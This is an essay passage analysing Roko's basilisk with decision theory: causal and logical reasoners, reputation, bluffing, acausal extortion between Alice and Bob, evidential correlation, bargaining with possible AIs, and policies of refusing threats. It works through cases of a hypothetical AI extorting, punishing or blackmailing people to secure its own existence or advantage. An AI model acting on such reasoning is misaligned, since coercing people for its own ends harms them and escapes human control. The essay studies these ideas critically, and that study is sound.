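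An AI might also value retribution for its own sake. In the game above, the −1 for punishing would become a positive number, and the AI would punish her without having committed to it. Telling her about such an AI would be a warning rather than a threat. f would then depend on how likely an AI is to value retribution, and on whether it would single out people who did not help to build it. It could just as easily resent people who had been cruel to each other, or the engineers who made it.

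Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might change its goals to favour revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and then reveal the change to deter opponents from attacking. This would work on opponents who learned of the change before deciding whether to attack. But an AI that gave itself a desire for revenge on people who hadn't helped create it would deter nobody, because they would already have made their choice.

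Reputation is a better reason for a causal reasoner to punish. After its creation, the AI may meet other agents that it wants to intimidate, such as rival AIs, and it could make an example of the people who refused to help. The AI would be threatening those later agents, who would not yet have made their choices, so it would not need to have committed itself before it existed.

Carrying out the threat would probably not impress other agents. Schelling thought that someone could stake a reputation on a threat only if the present dispute was continuous with later ones. The AI comes into existence only once, so no later agent will face the same demand to build it. The AI would also be punishing people for ignoring a threat it had never delivered, which is weak evidence of whether it carries out the threats it does deliver. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI able to rewrite its own goals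 has less to lose by breaking its word, because it could win back trust by changing itself again. Others would therefore give less weight to its record.

Punishing people could gain the AI a reputation for carrying out its threats. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a post about Schelling's 1960 book, observes that this kind of reputation is harder to build than one for keeping promises. Keeping a promise gives evidence that someone will keep the next one, but a successful threat never has to be carried out, so it doesn't show whether the threatener would have acted. An AI that wanted this reputation would need some people to defy it, and it could punish those who had refused to help.

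Selten's chain store paradox, which Econlib gives as an example of subgame perfection, is a puzzle about reputation. Suppose a firm has branches in twenty towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. A price war in the first town would be expensive but might scare off the other competitors. In the twentieth town, the firm has nobody left to scare off, so it won't fight there. Fighting in the nineteenth therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten called this a paradox because he doubted that a sensible firm would behave that way. If he was right, backward reasoning doesn't rule out an AI that punishes for the sake of its reputation, and f has to allow for one.

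### Committing before looking

Some defenders of the basilisk suggest that as soon as the AI exists, before it checks any records of what people did, it could commit itself to punishing whoever refused. From its own point of view, it would then resemble someone making a threat before the target has chosen.

In this version the AI itself makes the threat. But it cannot commit to the threat before it exists, and by then people have already made their choices, whether or not it knows what they were. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a particular person refused. With the figures in the game above, committing to punish her if she refused gives the AI an expected loss of 0.9 and does not change the probability that she refused.

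*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes at any point after birth. Even a commitment made in childhood would come too late to affect the prediction. People who try to predict a future AI also rely on facts that predate it, so the AI could never make a commitment early enough to influence their predictions.

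*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a related case in which the AI is the victim. A blackmailer uses the AI's original source code to predict whether it will pay. The AI could rewrite itself so that it would refuse, but under causal decision theory it doesn't, because rewriting itself now cannot affect a prediction based on the old code. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a fault in the theory. Anyone who agrees with them has less reason to assume that a very capable AI would follow causal decision theory.

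A commitment to punish could be useful to an AI that already existed while people were still deciding how much to help it. A weak system might bind itself to punish its operators later if they did not make it stronger. However, it would have to tell them about the commitment, which would make this ordinary extortion.

### An AI that treats its decision as a prediction

An AI that follows a logical decision theory could regard punishing people as a way to influence what they did long before, if they had predicted its conduct. Here too the AI would be making the threat, and it would not need to have committed itself before it existed.

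*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this ability "costless commitment". In Parfit's desert, a traveller who followed causal decision theory would want some device that forced her to pay the driver later. A traveller who followed functional decision theory would simply pay, because when facing an accurate predictor she treats her decision process as if it were as visible as a public promise. The paper adds that this is a matter of degree, and that the commitment works better the more accurately the other party can predict. In Roko's case the predictors are people trying to foresee the behaviour of a mind that nobody has designed. (Whether their predictions could still motivate an AI to punish them is the main question in the acausal version of the argument.)

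An AI would follow such a theory only if its designers built it in or its training produced it. Horosphere's 2026 post quotes a LessWrong user called Tailcalled, who argued that an AI might find it useful to become an agent that makes acausal deals, but only deals that start after it has changed. A causal reasoner changes itself for future benefits, and it sees no benefit in trying to influence people who have already acted. Horosphere accepts this if "useful" means causally useful, but replies that an AI could also consider the logical connection between its decision and people's past predictions of it. An AI that does this already follows a logical decision theory, so the reply doesn't explain how it came to follow one.

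Horosphere's view of the basilisk depended on this step. Horosphere says they first dismissed it on causal grounds, though with some unease, and then found that it made sense after learning about functional decision theory.

### Why a threatener would prefer to bluff

Yudkowsky thinks the threat fails even if causal decision theory is wrong. His main statement on the subject, from 2014, appears in full in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong guide for people anxious about the basilisk. He begins with the objection that punishing gains the AI nothing, and grants that many challenges to causal decision theory also apply to that objection. Even so, he argues, an AI that could influence people through their predictions would do best if they believed in the punishment and it then punished nobody.

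Suppose that a thousand people consider the threat and a hundred of them help. Each helper adds 10 to the AI's payoff, and each punishment subtracts 1. An AI that carries out the threat gains 1000 from the helpers and loses 900 by punishing everyone else, so it finishes 100 ahead. A bluffing AI finishes 1000 ahead if the same hundred people help it.

A sincere AI does better than a bluffing one only if its sincerity brings in more helpers, which requires that people can tell the two apart. With these figures, a sincere AI would need 182 helpers to do as well as a bluffing AI with 100. If punishing someone reduced its gain by only 0.01, it would need 101. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't depend on this loss being large. When the loss is small, even a slight ability to detect sincerity could make sincerity worthwhile, but without that ability, bluffing is always at least as good.

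Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might manage to rule out bluffing, but he saw no reason why a person would work so hard to give a blackmailer a motive to carry out the threat. He also wrote that there were other obstacles but chose not to describe them. Nobody else can judge those obstacles, so they should not count for much.

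### Whether a rough model of the AI would be enough

Much of Horosphere's 2026 post replies to LessWrong users' answers to an earlier question about acausal extortion. It disputes, among other things, the claim that a person would need a detailed model of the AI for the extortion to work. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* makes a strong version of this claim, and its author would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to simulate an AI well enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it. The guide tells worried readers that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count and cannot hurt them.

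Horosphere answers that almost everything in such a mind is irrelevant to whether it would punish someone. On this view, the decision depends only on the argument for punishing, which is short enough for a human to follow. So a person who has understood that argument has modelled the only part of the AI that affects the decision.

The same post raises a difficulty for this answer. The AI could work through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, conclude that it ought to punish, and then ignore the conclusion. Horosphere replies that under a logical decision theory the same reasoning determines both what the person expects and what the AI does, so if the AI can discard the conclusion, the person was mistaken to accept it.

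This reply concedes the point in dispute. The person needs to know whether the AI would discard the conclusion, and that depends on how the rest of its mind works, which she was supposed to be able to leave out. Similarly, someone can understand why a general who has burned the bridges behind him will keep fighting without knowing whether a particular general has done so.

Horosphere is right that a rough model is sometimes enough. A driver can predict that an oncoming stranger will stay on his side of the road, although she knows almost nothing about him, because she has seen thousands of other drivers do so. Nobody has seen whether an AI that makes threats carries them out. The argument shows how an AI would behave if it acted on that argument, but not how many of the AIs that people might build would do so, so a person who follows it still has no estimate of f.

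### How a lower f changes the threat's leverage

The threat's leverage is pfL, so it is proportional to f. The table uses the same values as before, L = 1000 and c = 20, and the same assumption that the person's help hardly affects whether the AI exists.

| f | Leverage at p = 0.2 | Leverage at p = 1 | Gain from helping at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 100 | +80 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 10 | −10 |
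| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 | −19 |

If f is 0.001, even someone certain that the AI will exist should give up no more than 1 to escape its punishment, and helping would mean giving up 20. This also answers the version of the threat in which the AI only wants to be built sooner, because when f is this low, even a p close to 1 does not justify helping.

In reply to the point about wasted resources, Horosphere argues that the AI could use far fewer by punishing people in only a small, randomly selected share of the possible universes in which it exists. Schelling had a similar idea about war. According to the Royal Swedish Academy, he argued that a country can more easily make a threat credible if retaliation is uncertain, because the uncertainty reduces the expected loss from retaliating. But making punishment rarer also lowers f. If an AI that was certain to follow through decided to punish in only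 one universe in a thousand, f would fall from 1 to 0.001. A causal reasoner would still prefer not to spend even the few resources that this rarer punishment required.

None of this gives an exact value for f, and 0.001 is as much an invented figure as 0.1. But a person can break her estimate down into five possible sources: builders who program the punishment, a taste for retribution, a concern for reputation, a commitment made before looking, and a logical decision theory. If she gives each a one in 5,000 chance of leading the AI to punish her, and ignores any overlap, f is 0.001. For f to be 0.1, those chances would have to average one in 50.

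## The case that the threat can work without causation

Roko relied on the last of the five reasons an AI might have to punish people, which is that it follows a logical decision theory. Such an AI might punish people because its decision is linked to their earlier predictions of it. But the decision of a person facing the threat is similarly linked to the decisions of everyone else facing the same choice, and these links can count against helping to build the AI.

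### Alice and Bob

The simplest case of such a link is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner who gives the other agent a chance q of cooperating expects 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting, so she defects whatever q is. But identical agents always choose alike, so either both get 2 or both get 1, and each does better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein add that the match need not be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice 90% of the time, an evidential reasoner expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. The expected payoffs are equal at 75%.

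Roko applied this reasoning to agents who live at different times. In the usual retelling, Alice lives first and Bob later, both follow a logical decision theory, and each knows the other's source code. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Bob could adopt a policy of doing things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not.
2. Alice has read Bob's code, so she knows which policy he will follow, although nobody has built him yet.
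3. Bob knows that she has read it. To predict him, she had to work through the same calculation that he is now working through, so he can reason as if his choice of policy also settles her prediction.
4. If Alice would pay to avoid the bad outcome, Bob gets the money by being the kind of agent that carries out the threat.
5. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, so she pays.

If Bob followed causal decision theory, the argument would stop at step 3. He would regard Alice's choice as already fixed, and she would see this in his code and keep her money.

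The prisoner's dilemma supports this argument less than it seems to. The two copies cooperate because both of them gain from it, whereas Alice would have been better off if she had never read Bob's code. Step 4 also assumes that Alice would pay, but this game has two stable outcomes, like the earlier game between a person and the AI. Either Bob punishes refusal and Alice pays, or Bob punishes nobody and Alice keeps her money.

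Allowing for correlated choices does not settle which of the two outcomes for Alice and Bob to expect. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised for such cases. In a dependency equilibrium, each agent's action is the best one available given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. But Treutlein shows that Nash equilibria are also dependency equilibria, and both outcomes for Alice and Bob are Nash equilibria. Someone who accepts every step up to the third can therefore still expect Alice to keep her money.

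### What Alice has that people today lack

Alice has Bob's source code, but nobody has the code of a threatening future AI, because nobody has written it. A person who imagines such an AI is picking one design out of a great many. Horosphere replies that the person only needs to understand the argument for punishing, but understanding it doesn't tell her whether a particular AI would act on it.

Bob also needs an accurate model of Alice. He has to know whether her decision depended on his policy, and not only whether she paid, because punishing people who never considered the matter could not have influenced them. Roko seems to have recognised this, because he suggested that the AI would single out people who had thought about the argument, as they were the most likely to have simulated it. In *Acausal trade*, a 2017 series of posts, Stuart Armstrong stresses how little such parties know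 about each other. They may have statistics about what kinds of agents tend to exist, but an unusual agent cannot tell the others that it exists. Armstrong has in mind agents with no causal contact at all. A future AI would know more because people leave records, but these would show who gave money and seldom why.

The argument also requires that Alice and Bob follow the same kind of decision theory and that each knows this about the other. Most people have never settled on one. If someone helps because fear kept her awake, her decision did not come from Bob's calculation, and his policy did not determine it.

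The easiest assumption to relax is that Alice is certain Bob will exist. According to LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade*, each party only has to infer some probability that a suitable partner exists. The threat then weakens in proportion to that probability. If Bob is certain to exist and to follow through, his leverage over Alice is L, which is 1000 with the usual figures. If p is 0.01 and f is 0.001, his leverage is 0.01.

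### The strongest recent defence

Horosphere's 2026 post relies on the simplicity of the argument instead of on source code. The AI it describes wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. It reasons that people who work out that it would punish them will be more likely to help, and that AIs with this policy will therefore exist in a larger share of worlds. The human and the AI share this reasoning, which Horosphere calls a "logical cause" of what each does and compares to Newcomb's problem.

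Horosphere admits that the question of whether the AI should punish people might have two stable answers. People who see that the answer is yes will help build the AI, which confirms that answer, while people who see that the answer is no will ignore the threat, which may confirm that one too. Horosphere thinks the outcome depends on how many people still find the idea disturbing despite all the counterarguments, and even though they do not want the AI to exist. Some of them will presumably act on their fear, and the argument is so general that nobody can safely assume it applies only to others.

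The 2016 LessWrong survey is the right kind of evidence to look for, but it measures anxiety, and the AI gains only if more people help than would have helped without the threat. About a fifth of respondents reported some anxiety, but the figures do not show that any of them did anything to bring such an AI about. If anxious people mostly carried on as before, the AI's policy would have gained it very little.

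Horosphere also points out that LessWrong's users agree that the threat fails but disagree about why, and concludes that the question is still open. However, disagreement about which objection is decisive is not evidence for the threat, because the threat fails if any one of the objections is right. If there were five independent objections, each with an even chance of being correct, the chance that all five were wrong would be 1 in 32, or about 0.03. The real objections overlap, so the true figure would be higher.

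Horosphere takes seriously an objection based on acausal norms, which are rules that would benefit every mind in some large group if most of them complied. A rule against harming others to influence them is a natural candidate, and an AI might follow it so that more powerful minds would do the same. Horosphere calls this a comforting thought that is hard to discard, but doubts that it protects humans, because they cannot take part fluently in acausal dealings. That doubt is reasonable, but if humans are too clumsy at acausal reasoning to benefit from its rules, they are also less likely to predict correctly what a particular AI would do, which gives the AI less reason to punish them.

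A more serious problem is that Horosphere treats other people's choices as fixed. Horosphere describes the people who face the threat as being in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. They would all be better off if they all refused, but anyone who refuses while the rest help risks punishment, so Horosphere expects even people who normally cooperate to give in. But if two minds that follow the same reasoning reach the same conclusion, then a person's choice is linked to the choices of other people thinking about the threat, who resemble her much more closely than the AI does.

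### What refusing indicates about other people

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains this kind of link with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

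According to the letter, the organiser chose the players because they think alike, so a player who answers C has reason to expect more of the others to answer C too. With $38 at stake, C is the better news if it raises the share of the others she expects to cooperate by more than 5 ÷ 38, or about 13 percentage points. For people considering the AI's threat, refusing is like answering C, because each person who helps gains some safety for herself but makes the AI a little more likely for everybody.

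To include this in the calculation, let pH be the chance that the AI comes to exist given that the person helps, and pN the chance given that she refuses. Let fN be the chance that it punishes her given that it exists and she refused. As before, we assume that it spares helpers. If she helps, her expected result is

pH·V − c.

If she refuses, it is

pN·V − pN·fN·L.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the evidential gain from helping:

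**(pH − pN)V + pN·fN·L − c**

This has the same form as the causal gain, dV + pfL − c, but the probabilities mean something different. In the causal formula, d covers only what the person's help brings about, while the difference between pH and pN also covers what her choice indicates about other people.

Suppose the AI will exist if most of the people who hear of the threat decide to help, and otherwise will not. There are many thousands of them, so her own contribution makes practically no difference and d is 0. Before making up her mind, she thinks the two results equally likely. Let V be −50, c 20, f 0.1 and L 1000. The causal gain from helping is

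0 × (−50) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1000 − 20 = +30.

Now suppose she thinks her choice has a 70% chance of matching the majority's, because she reasons much as they do. If she helps, the AI's chance of existing is 0.7, and if she refuses, it is 0.3. The evidential gain is

(0.7 − 0.3) × (−50) + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1000 − 20 = −20 + 30 − 20 = −10.

The causal reasoner helps and the evidential reasoner refuses, although they agree about the AI, the punishment and what helping would involve. Their valuations of helping compared with refusing differ by 40. Half of this difference arises because the evidential reasoner treats her own refusal as evidence that other people are refusing too, which reduces the punishment she expects for refusing from 50 to 30. The other 20 counts against helping, because she would take her own help as evidence that others are helping and so would have to consider the AI, which she does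 not want, more likely.

The result changes with the strength of the correlation:

| Chance that her choice matches the majority's | pH | pN | Evidential gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +10 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −70 |

When the match is perfect, if this person refuses, so does the majority, and nobody builds the AI. The gain is therefore V − c, the same as for the pivotal engineer.

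Whether a correlation favours refusing depends on V. If V were +50 instead of −50, the gain would be +30 in every row, because the good news about V would exactly offset the weaker threat. If V were higher, a stronger correlation would make helping look better, but mainly because the person wanted the AI to exist anyway.

The correlation among real people may be weak. Oesterheld thinks that people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide. Someone who wants to know how many people will help a threatening AI can ask them, or look at what they have done since 2010. Her own decision then adds little evidence, so pH and pN become nearly equal. Soares and Fallenstein cite a related argument by the philosopher Ellery Eells, who held that evidential reasoners with enough self-knowledge mostly avoid acting for the sake of good news. A person who already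 knows how strongly the threat affects her has learned most of what her decision could reveal about people like her. For her, the evidential gain is close to the causal one, and whether the threat works depends on p and f, as before.

Correlation can also strengthen the threat. If the AI judged people by simulating typical members of a group, a causal reasoner would not expect helping to protect her, but an evidential reasoner would treat her own choice as evidence of what the typical member does. Suppose the typical member has a 0.7 chance of choosing as she does, and the AI has a 0.1 chance of punishing a group whose typical member refuses. Given that the AI exists, her chance of punishment is then 0.07 if she refuses and 0.03 if she helps. With p fixed at 0.5, the difference is worth 20, just enough to offset the burden of helping.

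But her choice may also be evidence about whether the AI will exist. With pH at 0.7 and pN at 0.3, and treating the two correlations as independent, the expected loss from punishment is 0.3 × 0.07 × 1000 = 21 if she refuses and 0.7 × 0.03 × 1000 = 21 if she helps. Helping no longer reduces that loss, and overall it is 40 worse than refusing. A defender who relies on simulations therefore needs people to resemble the simulated person closely, but also needs their choices to reveal little about how many others will help.

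### When the threat has already arrived

An evidential reasoner has a reason to refuse as long as refusing is good news about whether the AI will exist. If she already knew that it existed, or certainly would, pH and pN would both be 1, and with the same figures the gain from helping would be

0 × (−50) + 1 × 0.1 × 1000 − 20 = +80.

The same person who refused at −10 would now help. A threatener that understood this would try to convince her that its existence was already settled.

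Soares and Fallenstein describe several blackmail problems that exploit this kind of weakness. In one, a researcher who can predict an AI perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. After releasing it, the researcher demands $100 million to stop it from activating. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the AI will pay, so an AI that was certain to refuse would never face the demand. But once the virus is out, an evidential reasoner expects to lose $100 million given that it pays and at least $150 million given that it refuses, so it pays, as a causal reasoner would. Refusing can no longer be evidence that the researcher won't release the virus, because the AI already knows that it is out.

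In the retro-blackmail problem mentioned earlier, the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal reasoner declines to do so, and Soares and Fallenstein write that evidential decision theory suffers from "similar instability". An evidential reasoner that thought of the problem early enough could see binding itself to refuse as evidence that the researcher will predict a refusal. One that first considers the problem after the virus is released will pay, although it would have preferred beforehand to be an agent that refuses.

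Unlike an agent that has seen the virus, people thinking about a threatening AI have not seen such an AI or received a demand. A person could put herself in that agent's position only by treating her guess as an observation, for example by raising p to nearly 1 because the argument impressed her. The calculation that gave +80 would then rest on evidence she does not have.

In another of their cases, an AI that owns shares in a company thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the AI will pay. If the AI gets the request and pays, it can infer that there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million. If it refuses, it can infer that there is a scandal, so it loses $150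 million. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

The recommendation is very expensive for an AI that follows it regularly. An AI that would pay gets the request whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse gets the request only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky gives a smaller version, in which the demand is for $1,000 and a possible termite infestation would cost $1,000,000 to control. He objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender did not put the termites there and does not offer to remove them.

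Someone who helps a threatening AI in order to feel safe may be making the same mistake as the shareholder, which paid for good news about a scandal that its payment could not prevent. Her help protects her only if an AI later treats her differently because of it. Otherwise, she has given something up for a reassuring sign. The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "managing the news" in this way. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, does not establish it, since functional decision theory recommends the same choice there as evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory recommends against paying in the scandal case, because the scandal does not depend on anyone's prediction of the AI.

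### Bargaining with an AI that may never exist

A defender could present the demand as one side of a bargain instead of a threat. The person helps, the AI leaves her alone, and each considers the other's interests without any contact between them. The parties must decide how much each one's interests should count, which raises the question of whether an AI that will probably never exist should count as much as one that certainly will.

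In his series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong imagines that spokesmen for all possible agents meet before the universe begins, when none of them knows who will exist. He prefers to let each agent's weight shrink along with its probability of existing. If the spokesmen instead agreed to give every agent equal weight, an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as one certain to exist, and its weight would suddenly drop to nothing if its chance fell to zero.

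Treutlein reports a similar result from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who in 1972 studied bargaining between parties unsure of each other's type. They weighted each type by its prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone learns which types are present. One advantage is that splitting a type into two identical types does not change the bargain, as long as their probabilities add up to the original. The same rule would prevent a defender from increasing the threatening AI's claim by imagining a thousand slightly different versions of it, because each version would get a thousandth of the weight.

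Weighting by probability also reduces how much an existing agent should do for one that may not exist. Suppose that each of two agents can give the other a benefit of x at a loss of x²/2 to itself. If both are certain to exist, the best symmetrical bargain is for each to give 1. Each then loses 0.5 and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If each exists with an independent chance q, an agent that exists should give only q. It loses q²/2 and expects to receive q × q, for an expected net gain of q²/2. When q is 0.1, that gain is 0.005, so a partner that is ten times less likely to exist makes the bargain a hundred times less valuable. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". Treutlein finds roughly the same pattern when benefits grow with the square root of the resources spent, and a slower decline when they grow with the logarithm.

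A threat can shrink in the same way. Its leverage is pfL, so it already falls in proportion to p. An AI might also put less effort into punishing people who had thought it unlikely to exist, because its policy would have influenced them less, and f would then fall too. Suppose L is 1000, and f is 0.1 when p is 1 and falls in proportion to p. At p = 0.1, the leverage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1000, or 1, instead of the 10 it would be if f stayed at 0.1.

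However, some decision theorists hold that an agent should honour bargains it would have accepted in ignorance, even with parties that turn out not to exist. Oesterheld supports the general idea with an example. Two agents will each receive some control over a machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but they do not yet know which flavour. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each agent will be able to press one of two buttons. One button gives some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other gives 20% more cake to the other agent.

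Suppose the smaller portion is one unit, worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to the other. If each agent sends itself cake, each expects (2 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.5. If they agree to send everything to whoever prefers the flavour, one gets 2.2 units, worth 4.4, and the other gets nothing, so each expects 2.2. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover would be better off breaking the agreement. But both agents do better in expectation if they commit beforehand to ignore that news. By the same reasoning, an agent might commit to ignore the news that its partner does not exist.

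Armstrong (2017) rejects this extension in *Acausal trade*, another post in the series. The cake lovers could bind themselves because they existed before they knew the flavour, but no agent can bind itself before it exists. Once it exists, it gains nothing by giving something up to insure against never having existed ("Never-existence insurance always arrives too late"). Armstrong allows that an agent may still have reason to make this sacrifice if it could be a simulation run before the real agent existed, if a large network of other agents enforces such bargains, or if it cares about what happens in worlds where it never existed.

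Even people who accept bargains of this kind disagree about which probability to use. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe AI, humanity should run simulations and give planets to any simulated AI that spares the humans there. A hostile AI in our world might then spare people in case it was in one of the simulations. Matolcsi reports Nate Soares's objection that humanity's chance of success may already be too small for such offers to have much value. If success needed 75 more lucky coin flips, its probability would be about one in 38 billion trillion, and the successful versions of humanity would not have enough to give the others even one star. Matolcsi doubts that the chance is so low, and asks why it should be measured from the present instead of from 200 years ago, when much less was settled.

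The starting point can also matter for a threat. Suppose a person now gives the AI a probability of 0.01 but would have given it 0.2 before learning how AI was developing. If fL is 100, the threat's leverage is 1 on her present estimate and 20 on her earlier one. The leverage on her earlier estimate equals what she would lose by helping.

The cake lovers had a reason to use their earlier estimate because the agreement raised what each of them could expect, but the person facing the threat has no such reason. She gets 0 if she has no dealings with the AI and −20 if she helps it. The bargain looks good to her only if she assumes that without an agreement she would be punished rather than left alone. Bargaining theorists call the outcome without an agreement the disagreement point. Treutlein shows that when the parties choose their disagreement points to put pressure on each other, the resulting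 bargain can be worse than no bargain. If the disagreement point is a punishment of 1000, any demand below 1000 counts as a gain to her, so a defender who starts from there has assumed that the threat succeeds.

Armstrong's objection applies to the AI too, since it can adopt its policy only after it exists. Horosphere avoids this by supposing that the AI wants to exist in as many worlds as possible, which falls under Armstrong's exception for agents that care about worlds where they never existed. An AI could also choose its policy as if it did not yet know that it existed, as some logical decision theories recommend. So besides following a logical decision theory, the AI must have unusually broad goals or be willing to ignore the fact that it exists. If one powerful AI in ten followed such a theory, and one in ten of those met the further condition, this route would contribute at most 0.01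 to f. Its leverage over someone certain that the AI would exist would be 10, half of what she would give up by helping.

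## The case for refusing all such threats as a policy

An evidential reasoner pays a blackmailer whose virus is already running, although beforehand it would have preferred to be an agent that refuses. Defenders of logical decision theories conclude that an agent should choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise, and stick to it. If a threatener can predict that the agent will refuse, it gains nothing by threatening, so it leaves the agent alone. Roko relied on these theories to argue that the AI would have a reason to punish people, but they also support ignoring its threats.

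### Two policies and two threateners

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument with a simpler version of the virus case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A program will publish information that costs the blackmailer and his victim $1,000,000 each unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can predict her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he expects her to pay. Causal and evidential reasoners would pay, as they would in the virus case, so he blackmails them.

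A functional reasoner imagines her decision procedure producing each possible answer to the letter, and works out how the rest of the world would differ, including the blackmailer's prediction. He sends the letter and gets his $1,000 if he foresees that she will pay, and doesn't send it if he foresees that she will refuse. Refusing looks better, so she would refuse even with the letter in her hand. An updateless reasoner compares whole policies, using the probabilities she had before any letter came, and doesn't reconsider when one arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own theory that also chooses whole policies, though they think this matters only when several agents are involved.

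The policy helps only against a threatener that responds to it. With the usual figures, a demand of 20 and a punishment of 1000, and with follow-through certain, the results for the person are:

| Policy | Threatener that threatens only when it expects payment | Threatener that threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −20 | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1000 |

If a share s of threateners make threats regardless of the target's policy, refusing loses 1000 × s on average and giving in loses 20, so refusing is better when s is below 0.02. If those threateners carried out only one threat in ten, refusing would be better whenever s was below 0.2.

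Yudkowsky and Soares accept a limit of this kind. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 he demands. The functional reasoner therefore refuses, even after she receives a letter and knows he has made one of his rare mistakes. If his error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. So "never give in to threats" simplifies what the theory recommends.

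### Splitting ten dollars

Refusing is harder to justify when the demand is part of a deal that benefits both sides. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides $10, and one player, the proposer, says how to divide it. The other player, the responder, can accept the division or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. They play only once. A responder who reasons causally accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her $1. She could avoid this by rejecting every offer below the $5 she considers fair, but then she and a proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would both get nothing.

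Yudkowsky's answer, which began with his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is to accept unfair offers some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives the example of a proposer who demands $6 and leaves $4 for a responder who thinks $5 is fair. She should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then slightly below $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount he would get by making a fair offer, so he gains nothing by demanding more. She still gets $4 most of the time.

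Under the same rule, the responder accepts any demand above $5 with a probability slightly below $5 divided by the demand. *Ultimatum Game*, a page that explains Yudkowsky's proposal, also reports how often people accepted each offer in one experiment.

| Proposer keeps | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
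| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish greedy offers much more severely than the rule requires, but in both cases the proposer does best by offering half. People also accept $2 far more often when they know the experimenter barred the proposer from offering more. Rejecting the offer could not have led to a better one, so this proposer is like the threatener that threatens regardless.

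### What carries over to an AI that demands help

The principle of giving in so rarely that the demand isn't worth making also applies to the AI's threat. The fair split does not apply, because the threat creates nothing to divide. In the earlier game, the AI gained 10 from a person's help and she lost 20 by giving it, while both got 0 if they had no dealings.

Suppose the AI gains 10 if the person it threatens helps, and is bound to punish her at a loss of 1 to itself if she refuses. If she helps with probability q, its expected gain is 10q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 1/11. She therefore has to refuse at least ten times out of eleven to leave it with no expected gain. If the AI lost 100 by punishing her, she could help ten times out of eleven and it would still have no expected gain. Targets have to refuse more often when the threatener loses less by carrying out its threat.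 A bluffing AI loses nothing when she refuses, so she has to refuse every time to leave it with no expected gain. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer bluffing, which is a reason for people to refuse outright without calculating probabilities.

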